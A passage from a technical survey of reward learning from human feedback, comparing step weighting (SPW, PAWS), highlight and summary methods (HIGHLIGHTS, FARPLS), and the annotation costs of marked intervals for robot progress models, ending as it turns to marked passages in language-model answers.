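where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of values in an action, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the scale. A third method, adapted from an earlier system called D-REX, adds invented comparisons in which the expert's clip beats an ordinary one. The table shows success rates on seven of the tasks.

| Task | Cloning, no labels | SEABO, no labels | Plain, 100 labels | D-REX, 100 labels | SPW, 100 labels |
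|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 17.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 46.8 |
| Sweep | 16.8 | 54.4 | 40.4 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Sweep-into | 7.2 | 34.0 | 32.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Handle-pull | 29.6 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Dial-turn | 13.2 | 10.8 | 34.0 | 45.2 | 46.4 |
| Drawer-open | 72.0 | 1.6 | 93.3 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| Lever-pull | 15.6 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 66.0 | 98.4 |

SEABO, which uses the demonstration alone and no labels, usually achieves little, although it slightly beats SPW on sweep. Its poor results elsewhere are surprising because one demonstration did about as well as the true reward in Lyu and colleagues' own tests on walking, hopping and running. Running repeats the same movements, so an agent that stays close to the expert keeps running, whereas a robot arm can stay close by hovering near an early point of the demonstration and never finish the task. The locomotion recordings are also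 an easy test, since Choi and colleagues note that agents can learn good policies from such data even with a wrong reward.

D-REX matches or beats SPW on three of the seven tasks, so part of SPW's advantage over plain comparisons comes just from having a demonstration. But D-REX fails on box-close and lowers performance on lever-pull. Of two other ways to combine demonstrations with comparisons, cloning the expert first gave about the same results as comparisons alone, and training the reward model on SEABO's rewards first usually hurt performance.

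The most informative ablation keeps SPW's weights and changes only how they are used in training. Gao and colleagues used them as Hindsight PRIOR uses its attention weights, in an auxiliary loss that pulls each step's reward towards its share of the clip's total. Averaged over three tasks with 100 labels, this version succeeded 35% of the time, the same as the plain model, while SPW succeeded 49% of the time. With 200 labels, the success rates were 36% for this version, 32% for the plain model and 61% for SPW. The weights therefore helped substantially in SPW's objective but little, if at all, in the auxiliary loss.

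Gao and colleagues suspect that the auxiliary loss conflicts with the comparison loss. Another possible cause is the sign of the targets. When a clip's predicted total is negative, the step most like the expert's gets the lowest target in the clip, although the weights are meant to give it the highest.

They also varied the temperature and got the best results at 0.7, with weaker results as the weights became more even. This suggests that the weights matter, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from putting them on the right steps. Shuffling the weights within each clip would test this directly, because they would be just as uneven but fall on random steps. If SPW's advantage disappeared, that would be good evidence that it had found the decisive steps.

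The demonstrations may also have been unusually easy to match. The expert was a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and the compared clips came from the training of agents that used similar algorithms. A person steering the arm by hand would move differently, so the nearest expert step might be a poor guide to which moments matter.

Combining SPW with other methods had mixed results. It helped on two of three tasks when the program also chose which clips to compare, picking pairs on which several reward models disagreed. SPW and LiRE together did worse than either method alone.

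### PAWS: keeping the clip whole

Taranovic and colleagues respond to the same problem by abandoning single-step rewards. They argue that if a score was fitted to whole clips, an agent should use it only on whole clips, as it does in their method, PAWS.

PAWS first fits an advantage function $A(s,a)$ to the choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, following the regret model of Knox and colleagues. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, and copies those from better clips more strongly. The policy maximises

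$$\sum_{\text{clips}}e^{A_{\text{clip}}/\lambda}\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $A_{\text{clip}}$ is the sum of the advantages in a clip and $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. With $\lambda=1$, a clip whose total is higher by 2 counts 7.4 times as much. A very small $\lambda$ would make the policy copy only the few best clips, and a very large one would make it copy good and bad alike.

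PAWS chooses $\lambda$ based on the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of clip $i$. For example, three clips with weights of 7.4, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of about 1.6. On robot-arm tasks, Taranovic and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the effective sample size was 10% of the data.

The experiments compared PAWS with other methods on ten Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each. The preference labels were generated from an expert policy and favoured clips whose actions that policy was more likely to take.

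| Method | Success, 50 comparisons | Success, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Single-step advantages with a standard learner | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

PAWS has a clear lead with 500 comparisons, but with 50 it is barely ahead of Preference Transformer. Ten people also gave 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. With their answers, the simple version of PAWS opened a door 86% of the time, against 77% for Preference Transformer. The two did about equally well on the other task, pressing a button.

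An experiment by Taranovic and colleagues supports the argument about single steps. They trained an advantage function on 64-step clips, then updated the policy with shorter and shorter pieces. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The comparisons were the same throughout, so the scores evidently became less reliable as the pieces got shorter.

However, the recordings suited PAWS because they came from four policies of different skill, so a clip by a good policy was probably good throughout. If an otherwise excellent clip contained a mistake, PAWS would copy the mistake too. SPW should be most useful on mixed clips like that.

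Taranovic and colleagues didn't test SPW, and the two papers use different recordings and versions of the tasks, so we can't tell from their success rates which method is better. PAWS has the practical advantage of needing no demonstration.

The two methods could also work together. The PAWS paper suggests adding learned weights for individual steps, but one could use SPW's weights instead, multiplying each $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ by $w_t$. SPW's main weakness is that a low weight on the dropped lid keeps its reward model from learning that dropping it is bad. In PAWS, the same low weight would help by keeping the policy from copying the drop.

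## Showing annotators where to look: FARPLS and importance-based clips

SPW identifies which steps deserve weight and uses the result only in training. A program could also show such moments to annotators before they choose, whereas in POLITE people mark the highlights themselves. Several methods for picking these moments come from research on explaining trained agents to people.

### Moments where a lot is at stake

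Nobody has time to watch everything a self-driving car does, and most of it is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore designed an algorithm that cuts a short summary from an agent's runs. It scores the importance of each state by

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of its total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A state is important if the choice of action makes a big difference there. Here are three invented moments from a drive:

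| Situation | Estimated future reward of each action | $I(s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| City street, with another turning just ahead | Turn 90, drive on 89 | 1 |
| Motorway exit | Exit 90, drive on 60 | 30 |
| Bridge with a low wall | Stay in lane 90, brake 85, steer into the wall −100 | 190 |

The first two rows match common sense, since missing a motorway exit means a long detour. In the third, an uneventful bridge crossing gets the highest score because of an action no competent driver would consider. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and suggest using regret or the variance of the estimates instead.

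In a test on Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm ran 50 games, kept the five most important moments and showed each in a clip of 40 states. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so the five clips don't all show the same kind of event.

Forty people watched summaries of two players, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they chose the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these summaries as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant made it easier to tell the two weakest players apart. People's confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy, and in one comparison they chose better with the summaries than with random clips but felt no more confident. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, as in the user study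 in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

Amir and Amir built the method to help people understand a finished agent, not to collect preferences. Using it during preference learning would be risky because $Q$ would then depend on the current reward model. If that model has learned to reward the arm in the earlier example for moving fast, the summary will favour moments where the choice of action most affects speed. It could leave out the grasp, which the person would need to see to correct the mistake. Even with a fixed reward, a poor agent may not identify the states that people consider important, as Amir and Amir warn.

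### The action not taken

A clip of what an agent did doesn't show what else it could have done. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, add this with what they call contrastive highlights. At every state, the program also simulates the agent's second-best action and lets the agent continue as usual for $k$ steps. It then shows the real and the alternative path side by side, for the states with the highest

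$$I(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $s^{p}_{i+k}$ is the state the agent reaches after its preferred action, $s^{q}_{i+k}$ is the state it reaches after the second-best one, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of future reward from a state. Suppose the car at the motorway exit reaches a state worth 92 if it exits and 60 if it drives on, so the importance is 32. On the bridge, the importance no longer depends on what happens if the car steers into the wall. The second-best action there is braking, which might lead to a state worth 88 instead of 92, so the importance is only 4.

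But $V$ covers only what happens after the $k$ steps, so this measure, like Hindsight PRIOR's attention weights, can miss a brush against someone's sleeve if both paths end in the same place.

In two studies, with 90 and 50 people, participants had to work out which parts of the reward an agent prioritized. They did best when they saw both contrastive highlights and a breakdown of the agent's expected reward, rather than either one alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) extends the method so that a viewer can choose any state the agent visited and see the alternative.

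Both paths in a contrastive highlight belong to the same agent. *I Don't Think So* (2021) introduced DISAGREEMENTS to compare two agents. It finds states where the agents would act differently and shows what each does next. Summarizing each agent separately can hide their differences, because agents of very different skill may face the same critical moments and handle them the same way.

Such pairs would probably make good preference queries. Both clips branch from the same state, so a viewer's choice has to depend on what happens afterward. But the designers of these methods, like Amir and Amir, wanted to explain agents rather than collect preferences.

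### What people miss in robot videos

FARPLS, by contrast, is a labelling system for collecting preferences between robot trajectories. Before building it, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) watched 12 people compare trajectories using a plain interface modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues. (Hanfang Lyu, the first author, is not the Lyu behind SEABO.) Each participant compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up one of six cans and puts it in a bin. This took 15 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. Participants then watched a recording of their screen and explained what they had been thinking.

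Many annotators had trouble settling on criteria. One decided at first that the robot must not knock a can over, because it might then be unable to pick it up. Later he saw it push a can over and grab it anyway, and he changed his priorities. His earlier and later choices followed different standards, but a reward model would treat them as one set of preferences.

People also overlooked less noticeable features. One person missed a can bumping into the table. Videos also can't show contact force. Several people grew tired or bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

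### Keyframes and unusual features

FARPLS adds two kinds of highlight to the pair of videos. Buttons link to keyframes: collisions, the can's highest point, its closest approach to a table edge, the pick-up and the release. Hovering over a button shows a still image, and clicking it replays that moment in a loop. If both videos contain that kind of moment, the two moments replay together.

The second highlight is a chart of an unusual feature. The program measures 11 features of safety, efficiency and quality, including path length, power use and smoothness. For each video, it picks the feature that is furthest from the average over all videos, measured in standard deviations ($|x-\mu|/\sigma$). The chart shows where both videos fall in the overall distribution of that feature.

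An unusual feature may not be one on which the two videos differ. Take this invented pair, measured in standard deviations from the average:

| Feature | Video A | Video B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | +2.1 | +2.0 | 0.1 |
| Closest approach to a table edge | +1.2 | −1.3 | 2.5 |

FARPLS would chart path length, on which the videos hardly differ, and leave out the distance to the edge. The annotator could still see the difference in that distance by using the keyframe button for the closest approach. For comparisons, though, it would make more sense to use the last column to decide what to chart.

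FARPLS also changes the order of the pairs. It starts with varied pairs so that people quickly see the range of behaviour, then mixes easy and hard ones. About once every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier one. It praises people who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

### More consistent answers in more time

In the main study, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 others used a baseline with only the videos and a progress bar. Each participant compared 105 different pairs drawn from 30 trajectories, plus ten repeats.

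| | Baseline | FARPLS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 min | 31.3 min | 0.002 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.04 |

People were more consistent with FARPLS and found the work no harder, but they took 39% longer. A rough calculation indicates whether the extra time pays off. Ignore ties, and suppose that a person has a true preference for every pair and gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. Agreement of 79% means that 12% of answers are wrong, and agreement of 89% means that 6% are. The information in one answer is at most

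$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits, or 0.47 for the baseline and 0.68 for FARPLS. That is 44% more information per query but only about 3% more per minute. FARPLS would therefore help a team that can ask only a limited number of queries, but hardly one that pays annotators by the hour. The balance might improve in longer sessions, because the time per pair fell faster with FARPLS than with the baseline.

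Even this estimate may be too favorable, since consistent answers aren't always right. Someone who always picks the shorter path on the chart will be perfectly consistent, even if they would have chosen differently without the chart. FARPLS also praised people for consistency, which was what the study measured, while the baseline gave no such feedback. The study can't separate the effect of the highlights from those of the messages and the order of the pairs.

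There is better evidence that the display led people to consider more factors. In the baseline group, 18 of 21 people had neglected power use, 14 had neglected contact force, and 8 had neglected the angle between gripper and can. Yet both groups gave nearly the same rating when asked whether they might have overlooked something important. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the baseline group was overconfident.

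FARPLS did not train a reward model or a policy on the labels, citing too few participants and labels. So nobody knows whether the system leads to better robot behaviour or reduces the feedback needed.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a labelling interface by training policies on the feedback it collected. Ten experts gave feedback for 21 minutes with ordinary pairs and for 21 minutes with a display that arranges an agent's behaviours by similarity and lets people compare whole groups. They gave 87% more preferences with the new display, and it led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, the new display would still win seven or more sessions 17% of the time. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites this system as showing that a good interface reduces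 people's burden without lowering quality, which is a strong claim to base on ten sessions. Still, the study's design was good, because it held people's time constant and judged the resulting policies.

### Choosing the clips instead of marking them

A program can also choose which clips to ask about and show them without any marks. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and picked the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this led to worse performance than picking pairs at random.

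VARIQuery, which Daniel Marta, Simon Holk and colleagues presented in 2023, is also designed to select varied clips. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence of states into a short code and can roughly rebuild the sequence from it. Similar behaviours get similar codes. According to Holk, the program then picks clips from different clusters of codes. If 80 of 100 candidate clips showed a robot lying on its back, both clips in a random pair would show this 64% of the time, and the person's answer would then give almost no information. Picking from different clusters avoids most such pairs. Marta (2025) adds in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* that the method also estimates uncertainty, so that the most informative queries come first.

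Choosing queries this way takes no extra effort from the person, but it doesn't show them or the reward model which moment of a clip mattered. It is easy to combine with highlights, as in FARPLS, which both orders the pairs and marks them. *SENIOR* (2025) helps the viewer somewhat through selection alone, by favouring pairs that are easy to compare.

### When the display shapes the preference

Directing people's attention can change what they prefer. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified a choice by a single event, and they recommend telling viewers how likely such events are. Otherwise, a near miss that happens once in 50 games looks common when it appears in one of five clips.

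One FARPLS user said he compared power use when his main criteria, such as collisions, didn't distinguish two videos. He may have welcomed the information, but he might never have considered power use if the display hadn't shown it. If so, the designers' choice of features partly shaped his preference, and his label wouldn't reveal that. FARPLS users didn't find the extra information distracting, but people are poor judges of what influenced them.

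In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured such an influence directly. They taught 124 people the rules and scoring of a delivery game, then asked which of two paths showed better behaviour. One group saw the sum of rewards beside each path and another saw each path's regret, but neither was told to use these numbers. A third group saw only the paths.

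The two numbers can favour different paths. Suppose that each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1, reaching the goal is worth 50, and the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal:

| | Detour for coins | Straight towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves made and coins collected | 3 moves, 2 coins | 3 moves, no coins |
| Sum of rewards | −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 13 | 7 |
| Best total still attainable | 37 | 43 |
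| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The detour has the higher sum of rewards, while the direct path has the lower regret. Showing people one of these numbers shifted their choices significantly towards the path that scored better on it. All the groups had learned the same scoring, so the display had changed how they used it to choose.

The influence was useful here. Rewards learned on the assumption that people chose by the displayed number generally led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the third group's choices. But the experimenters could calculate correct numbers only because they knew the true reward. A display that draws attention to the wrong moments could similarly pull the learned reward away from what people want.

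Changing the question had a weaker effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards the path with the larger sum of rewards, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly encouraged another. Asking annotators to mark either bad events or bad decisions may therefore not separate the two cleanly.

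Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed numbers for whole paths, so their result is only indirect evidence about highlighted moments. A direct test would show the same pairs of trajectories to three groups: one with no highlights, one with the program's highlights, and one with highlights on random moments. If the random highlights also shifted people's choices, the display would be creating preferences as well as revealing them.

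## Marked intervals in robot video, and what they cost in annotators' time

Most of the large robot reward models that appeared in 2026 learn how far a task has progressed, not which of two clips a person prefers. We can therefore learn more from them about how much annotator time marking takes and whether marks are useful than about how much marks improve on comparisons.

Such a model takes a video of a robot and the task instruction, and estimates what fraction of the task is complete at each moment. The reward for an action is the change in that fraction, so it is negative when the robot undoes its own work.

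Elapsed time gives a measure of progress that needs no labelling. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains its model with a progress target of $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames. But if a robot drops a part and picks it up again, the target keeps rising throughout, and a recording that ends in failure gets no target. Several groups have therefore asked people to mark where things went wrong.

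### From a few marks to a progress curve

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on marks of this kind. A long task, such as assembling a model aeroplane, comes with a list of $K$ subtasks. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and whether it succeeded. They also mark an interval as "suboptimal" if the robot is clumsy but nothing has failed physically, for instance when it holds a screw at the wrong angle, and as "regressed" if the robot loses progress, for instance by dropping the screw.

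Every moment ends up with a label, as in Cui and Niekum's critiques, but here annotators mark only the bad moments and the rest count as normal. If an annotator overlooks a slip, the program treats it as good behavior.

Nobody assigns a number to any frame. If $k$ subtasks are complete and the current one has local progress $p$ between 0 and 1, the progress of the whole task is

$$P=\frac{k+p}{K}$$

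Fixed rules determine $p$, which reaches 1 at the end of a successful subtask. During an attempt, $p$ rises 20 times as fast in normal stretches as in suboptimal ones. If a successful subtask takes 10 seconds of normal work and 10 of suboptimal work, the normal half accounts for 95% of the increase. A regressed interval sets $p$ to zero, and the next attempt starts from there.

The program also has to decide how far a failed attempt had got before the failure. For inserting a screw, an attempt of $T$ seconds reaches

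$$p_{\text{last}}=0.95\,\min(1,\,T/9)$$

Cao and colleagues took these numbers from more than 20 trials, some with deliberate failures. The latest failures came just before the 95% mark, and the fastest run reached that mark in about nine seconds.

In their main example, the robot has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw when the screw slips:

| | First attempt | Screw falls | Robot fetches the drill, puts it back and reaches for the screw | Second attempt |
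|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 0 to 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 to 27.3 | 27.3 to 37.2 |
| Local progress | 0 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Change in whole-task progress | +0.098 | −0.098 | 0 | +0.111 |

The changes add up to one ninth, the same reward the robot would have received for inserting the screw on the first try, so it can't collect extra reward by dropping the screw and picking it up again. The loss falls on a single frame and is about 260 times as large as the gain from an ordinary frame of the second attempt.

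The rules assume that finished subtasks stay finished, so if the robot knocked off a wing while inserting the screw, the curve would still include credit for the wing. And the regressed interval starts only when the screw falls, although the mistake may have been a poor grip several seconds earlier. As with the crash on the icy road, ordinary reinforcement learning can trace the loss back to that mistake.

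But Cao and colleagues also use the progress scores for weighted imitation, which can't do this. The policy copies each recorded action with a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how much progress changes from one frame to the next. The robot's own actions get full weight if local progress rises by at least about 0.005 per frame, and zero weight if it falls by at least about 0.002. If the model's predictions matched the curve above exactly, both attempts would gain roughly 0.0035 per frame and the trip with the drill would gain nothing, so all three would get a weight of 0.5. The policy would copy 19 seconds of pointless movement as strongly as the successful insertion. Only the drop would get zero weight, so most of what the annotator recorded about this episode would be wasted.

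Weighted imitation still seems to have helped. Over two assembly tasks and two rounds of training, the weighted policies succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and the unweighted ones in 21. This suggests that a reward model trained on marks is useful, but it isn't evidence that marks work better than some other kind of label. In the first round, the same weighting method with scores from SARM2, an earlier progress model trained on the same annotations, did no better than unweighted imitation.

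### Minutes of marking per minute of video

Cao and colleagues also measured how long the marking takes, which few researchers in this field have done. Twelve annotators worked on 100 recordings, and two reviewers checked each annotation against the instructions.

| What annotators provided | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 76% |
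| Bad intervals only | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 90% |
| Subtask boundaries only | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 96% |
| Boundaries and bad intervals | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 90% |

The combined marks took 42% less time than numerical scores, and annotators followed the instructions more often. Marking only the boundaries took barely longer than playing the video once. Annotators already marking bad intervals need only another 0.1 minutes to add the boundaries, so they evidently spend most of their time watching.

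Marking can add proportionally less time to a query when the videos are long. With clips of a second or two, marking the decisive moment could easily triple the time per query. Suppose instead that someone compares two four-minute assembly videos by watching both at normal speed, which takes eight minutes and yields at most one bit. Marking both would take about twelve minutes, so marks would save time if they reduced the amount of video needed by more than a third. If people can compare videos reliably at double speed, the reduction would have to be more than two thirds.

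At 1.5 minutes of marking per minute of video, 15 recordings of a three- to five-minute task take one to two hours to mark, and 100 take 7.5 to 12.5 hours. With 15 marked recordings of each assembly task, Grana predicted progress more accurately than any of three other reward models did with 100. Part of its advantage came from training beforehand on 200 other tasks, which also had to be annotated. But for someone adding a new task, a better model saves more annotation time than a faster labelling method.

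The acceptance rates show that annotators followed the rules, but not whether they agreed on where the robot went wrong. Cao and colleagues also didn't train a model on the numerical scores, so we know that marks take less of annotators' time than scores do, but not whether they work as well for training. Reviewers' time would add to the annotators' time.

Marking can be much quicker when the recordings are short. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Event2Reward* that, for each task, marking the setbacks in five imperfect recordings of a robot arm took about one minute of human effort, or 12 seconds per recording. But their model had already learned from a far larger set of marks. To create that set, people inspected about 100,000 recordings and annotated the 72,592 that the researchers kept.

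A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotated the same recordings independently. In one subset of 8,146 recordings, it agreed with the human annotator on the main kind of event 88% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings where the two annotations conflicted or left something unresolved, and sided with the person in 1,079 cases and with the model in 230. A program could probably do much of the marking, but people are still clearly better at the hard cases.

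### The same model with and without marks

The best evidence that the marks themselves help comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues retrained RoboMeter on the two assembly tasks, once with its original targets and once with curves built from marks. They tested both versions and the released model on two measures. The ranking measure is how often a moment of good execution scores higher than a moment of bad execution from the same subtask in another recording. The setback measure is how often the score drops within three seconds of a marked failure and is higher again at a later good moment.

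| | Aeroplane, ranking | Aeroplane, setbacks | Car, ranking | Car, setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released RoboMeter | 69.0% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Retrained, original targets | 63.9% | 59.7% | 76.0% | 49.3% |
| Retrained, targets from marks | 83.8% | 70.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| Random scores | 50% | about 60% | 50% | about 60% |

All four figures rose with the marks, but random scores also do quite well on the setback measure, though a score that never falls gets 0%. The measure checks whether the lowest of the $k$ scores in the three seconds after the failure is below both the earlier and the later score. For random scores, the chance of this is $k/(k+2)$. With about one score per second, $k$ is 3 and the chance is 60%. On the aeroplane task, neither version without marks detected setbacks any better than chance. The version with marks was modestly better than chance on that task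 and much better on the car task.

The ranking measure uses only 12 moments of bad execution per task, so a few unusual ones could shift it a lot. Both measures use human marks as the standard, which favours a model trained on similar marks. Cao and colleagues didn't train policies on the two retrained versions, so the effect on robot behaviour is unknown.

### Timed labels in FLORA

*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) uses similar marks to train a reward model that labels robot recordings automatically. Annotators fill in a table for each recording, with a row for each action, its start and end times, and its outcome (success, normal, suboptimal or failure). If they choose suboptimal or failure, they must describe the problem. The reward model then learns to label every half second as normal, suboptimal or failure.

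These labels are closer to judgements of decisions than Grana's are. Annotators label an action "failure" if it causes a serious failure, and they may use later footage to spot an earlier mistake. A later recovery doesn't improve the label of the step that made recovery necessary.

On 40 recordings it had not seen, FLORA found 53% of the failure steps. None of the ten general-purpose models found more than 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found none. But FLORA also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. The test contains 300 failure steps and 3,942 normal ones, so FLORA flagged about 160 steps correctly and about 430 wrongly. Nearly three quarters of its failure labels were wrong, which would be a serious problem if an agent lost reward for every step labelled a failure.

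The large difference in failures found may also be partly due to how failure is defined. GPT-6 Astra detected that a part had fallen on the table but labeled this suboptimal. FLORA scored only slightly higher on detecting bad actions in general, with 47.7 against 44.8 out of 100. So the human labels may have mainly trained FLORA to distinguish clumsy actions from failures the way its annotators do. Leng and colleagues didn't train a version without the timed labels, which would have shown how much those labels contribute.

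### Keyframes that decide what a robot copies

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses marks to choose which parts of a recording a robot should imitate. Annotators mark keyframes where the state of the task changes because the robot makes progress, gets stuck, loses progress or recovers. Each keyframe gets a number, with 0 for the starting state, 100 for completion and negative values for anything worse than the start. A robot that lifts a beaker and then knocks it over might go from 0 to 30 to −20. Annotators also describe the state and the action, explain the change and suggest a correction.

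This brings back the numerical scoring that Grana's annotators found slow, but only at about 13 moments per recording. A model called VLAC-CUT learns to predict the scores and cuts new recordings into segments. The robot learns from the segments that make progress or recover from an error. The program discards segments where the robot is idle or causes a failure, instead of giving them a low reward.

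Zhai and colleagues tested this on four laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks. Two people supervised twelve robots, and one of the people took over by remote control when a robot got into trouble. In each comparison, one policy learned from these corrections alone, and another also learned from the segments VLAC-CUT kept. Both started from the same policy and received the same number of corrections.

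Adding the segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large across seven comparisons, and 2.2 times as large on average. In the second round of a task with a microplate reader, for example, corrections alone raised the success rate from 45% to 60%, while corrections and segments together raised it to 90%.

These gains are large, but they don't show how much the marks helped, because the better policies had between 100 and 334 additional segments to learn from. Any extra practice data might have helped to some extent. Zhai and colleagues argue that uncut recordings would have taught the robot to repeat its errors, which is plausible, but they didn't train a policy on them to check.

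The equal budgets also cover only the corrections, not the annotation of the 331,762 keyframes in VLAC-CUT's training set. Even at ten seconds per keyframe, which is optimistic given how much writing each one requires, that would take more than 900 hours. Spending that much time makes sense only if the annotations are used for many later tasks.

### Marks against comparisons of whole recordings

RoboMeter's comparisons take almost no annotator time. A program pairs a successful recording with a failed one, a recording of the requested task with one of a different task, or a normal recording with a copy that runs partly backwards. The better recording in each pair is already known, so nobody has to choose. The model takes both videos as input and predicts which is better through a separate output, so comparisons affect the progress scores only through shared layers, as the marks do in POLITE.

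Liang and colleagues removed these components to see what they contribute. The table shows how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful recordings of the same task, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Simulated tasks | Real recordings from new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons, including failed recordings | 0.92 | 0.64 |

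Comparisons clearly help, and any system that needs hours of marking has to compete with them. But this measure concerns whole recordings, as do most of the comparisons. A model can correctly rank one assembly below another without detecting when the screw fell. That would explain why RoboMeter did no better than chance at detecting setbacks on the aeroplane task.

Nie and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Their marks say only that progress was lower at one moment than at another. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, its progress in between should be lower than both before the drop and after the recovery. Let $p_a$ and $p_r$ be the model's scores for those two moments and $m$ a small margin. The loss at a moment $t$ in between is

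$$\big[\max\big(0,\;p_t-\min(p_a,p_r)+m\big)\big]^2$$

With invented scores of 0.60 before the robot drops the cup and 0.55 after it recovers, and a margin of 0.1, a score of 0.65 in between incurs a penalty of 0.04. Any score up to 0.45 incurs no penalty, so the annotator doesn't have to decide how much progress was lost in the drop.

Nie and colleagues started from one model trained on elapsed time and continued its training in several ways. They used each version to reward a simulated robot arm on four tasks, with five runs per task. The figures are success rates averaged over all of the arm's training.

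| Continued training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and preferences between whole recordings | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and marked setbacks | 36.7% |
| Same mixture of recordings, loss for the marks switched off | 19.1% |

The versions with preferences and with marks had the same extra recordings, and the last row shows that the recordings alone didn't produce the gain. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn something from marks that it doesn't learn from preferences between whole recordings. But marks weren't enough by themselves, because without elapsed time the model's scores varied by only 0.002 within a recording, which left the robot almost no reward to learn from.

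The preferences made no difference here, which is surprising given RoboMeter's results. They might help if they were applied directly to the scores of single steps, or if people compared short clips. The test also equalised the recordings but didn't control for human effort. A program can derive a preference when one attempt succeeds and another fails, but a person has to find and mark each setback.

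None of these five projects tested whether marks or comparisons work better when annotators spend the same amount of time on each. In such a test, two groups of annotators would get the same recordings and the same number of minutes. One group would mark setbacks, and the other would choose between clips. Researchers would then train the same reward model on each set of answers and compare the resulting policies. They should also include a third model trained only on automatic comparisons, since those take hardly any human time.

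On short tasks, annotation would take very little time. In the minute that Nie and colleagues' annotators spent on five recordings, someone could make about 15 comparisons at four seconds each, or fewer if the clips are long. Training on the robots would take longer. Nie and colleagues trained each real-robot policy for 30 minutes, with three runs on each of six tasks, so every additional kind of feedback would need another nine hours on the robots.

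## Marked passages in language-model answers

Two studies of language-model training have come closer to comparing marked passages with ordinary preferences between whole answers at equal annotation time. People gave both kinds of feedback, and the researchers reported how long each took.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on machine translation, describes this in the usual terms for an agent, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. A passage that someone marks as false or helpful is a run of consecutive steps in that trajectory, so it is a highlight.

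Preferences between whole answers leave even more unexplained for language models than preferences do in robotics, because a robot's reward model scores each step, while a language model's reward model usually gives the whole answer one score. The training program then applies that score at the last token.

### An answer with one false clause

Suppose someone asks a model how long the Eiffel Tower took to build and how tall it is. The model answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, after ten years of work. It is 330 metres tall." The work took about two years, but the rest of the answer is true.

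Language models often learn from rewards by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, the value model, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, written $V(s_t)$. The training signal for the token at step $t$ is

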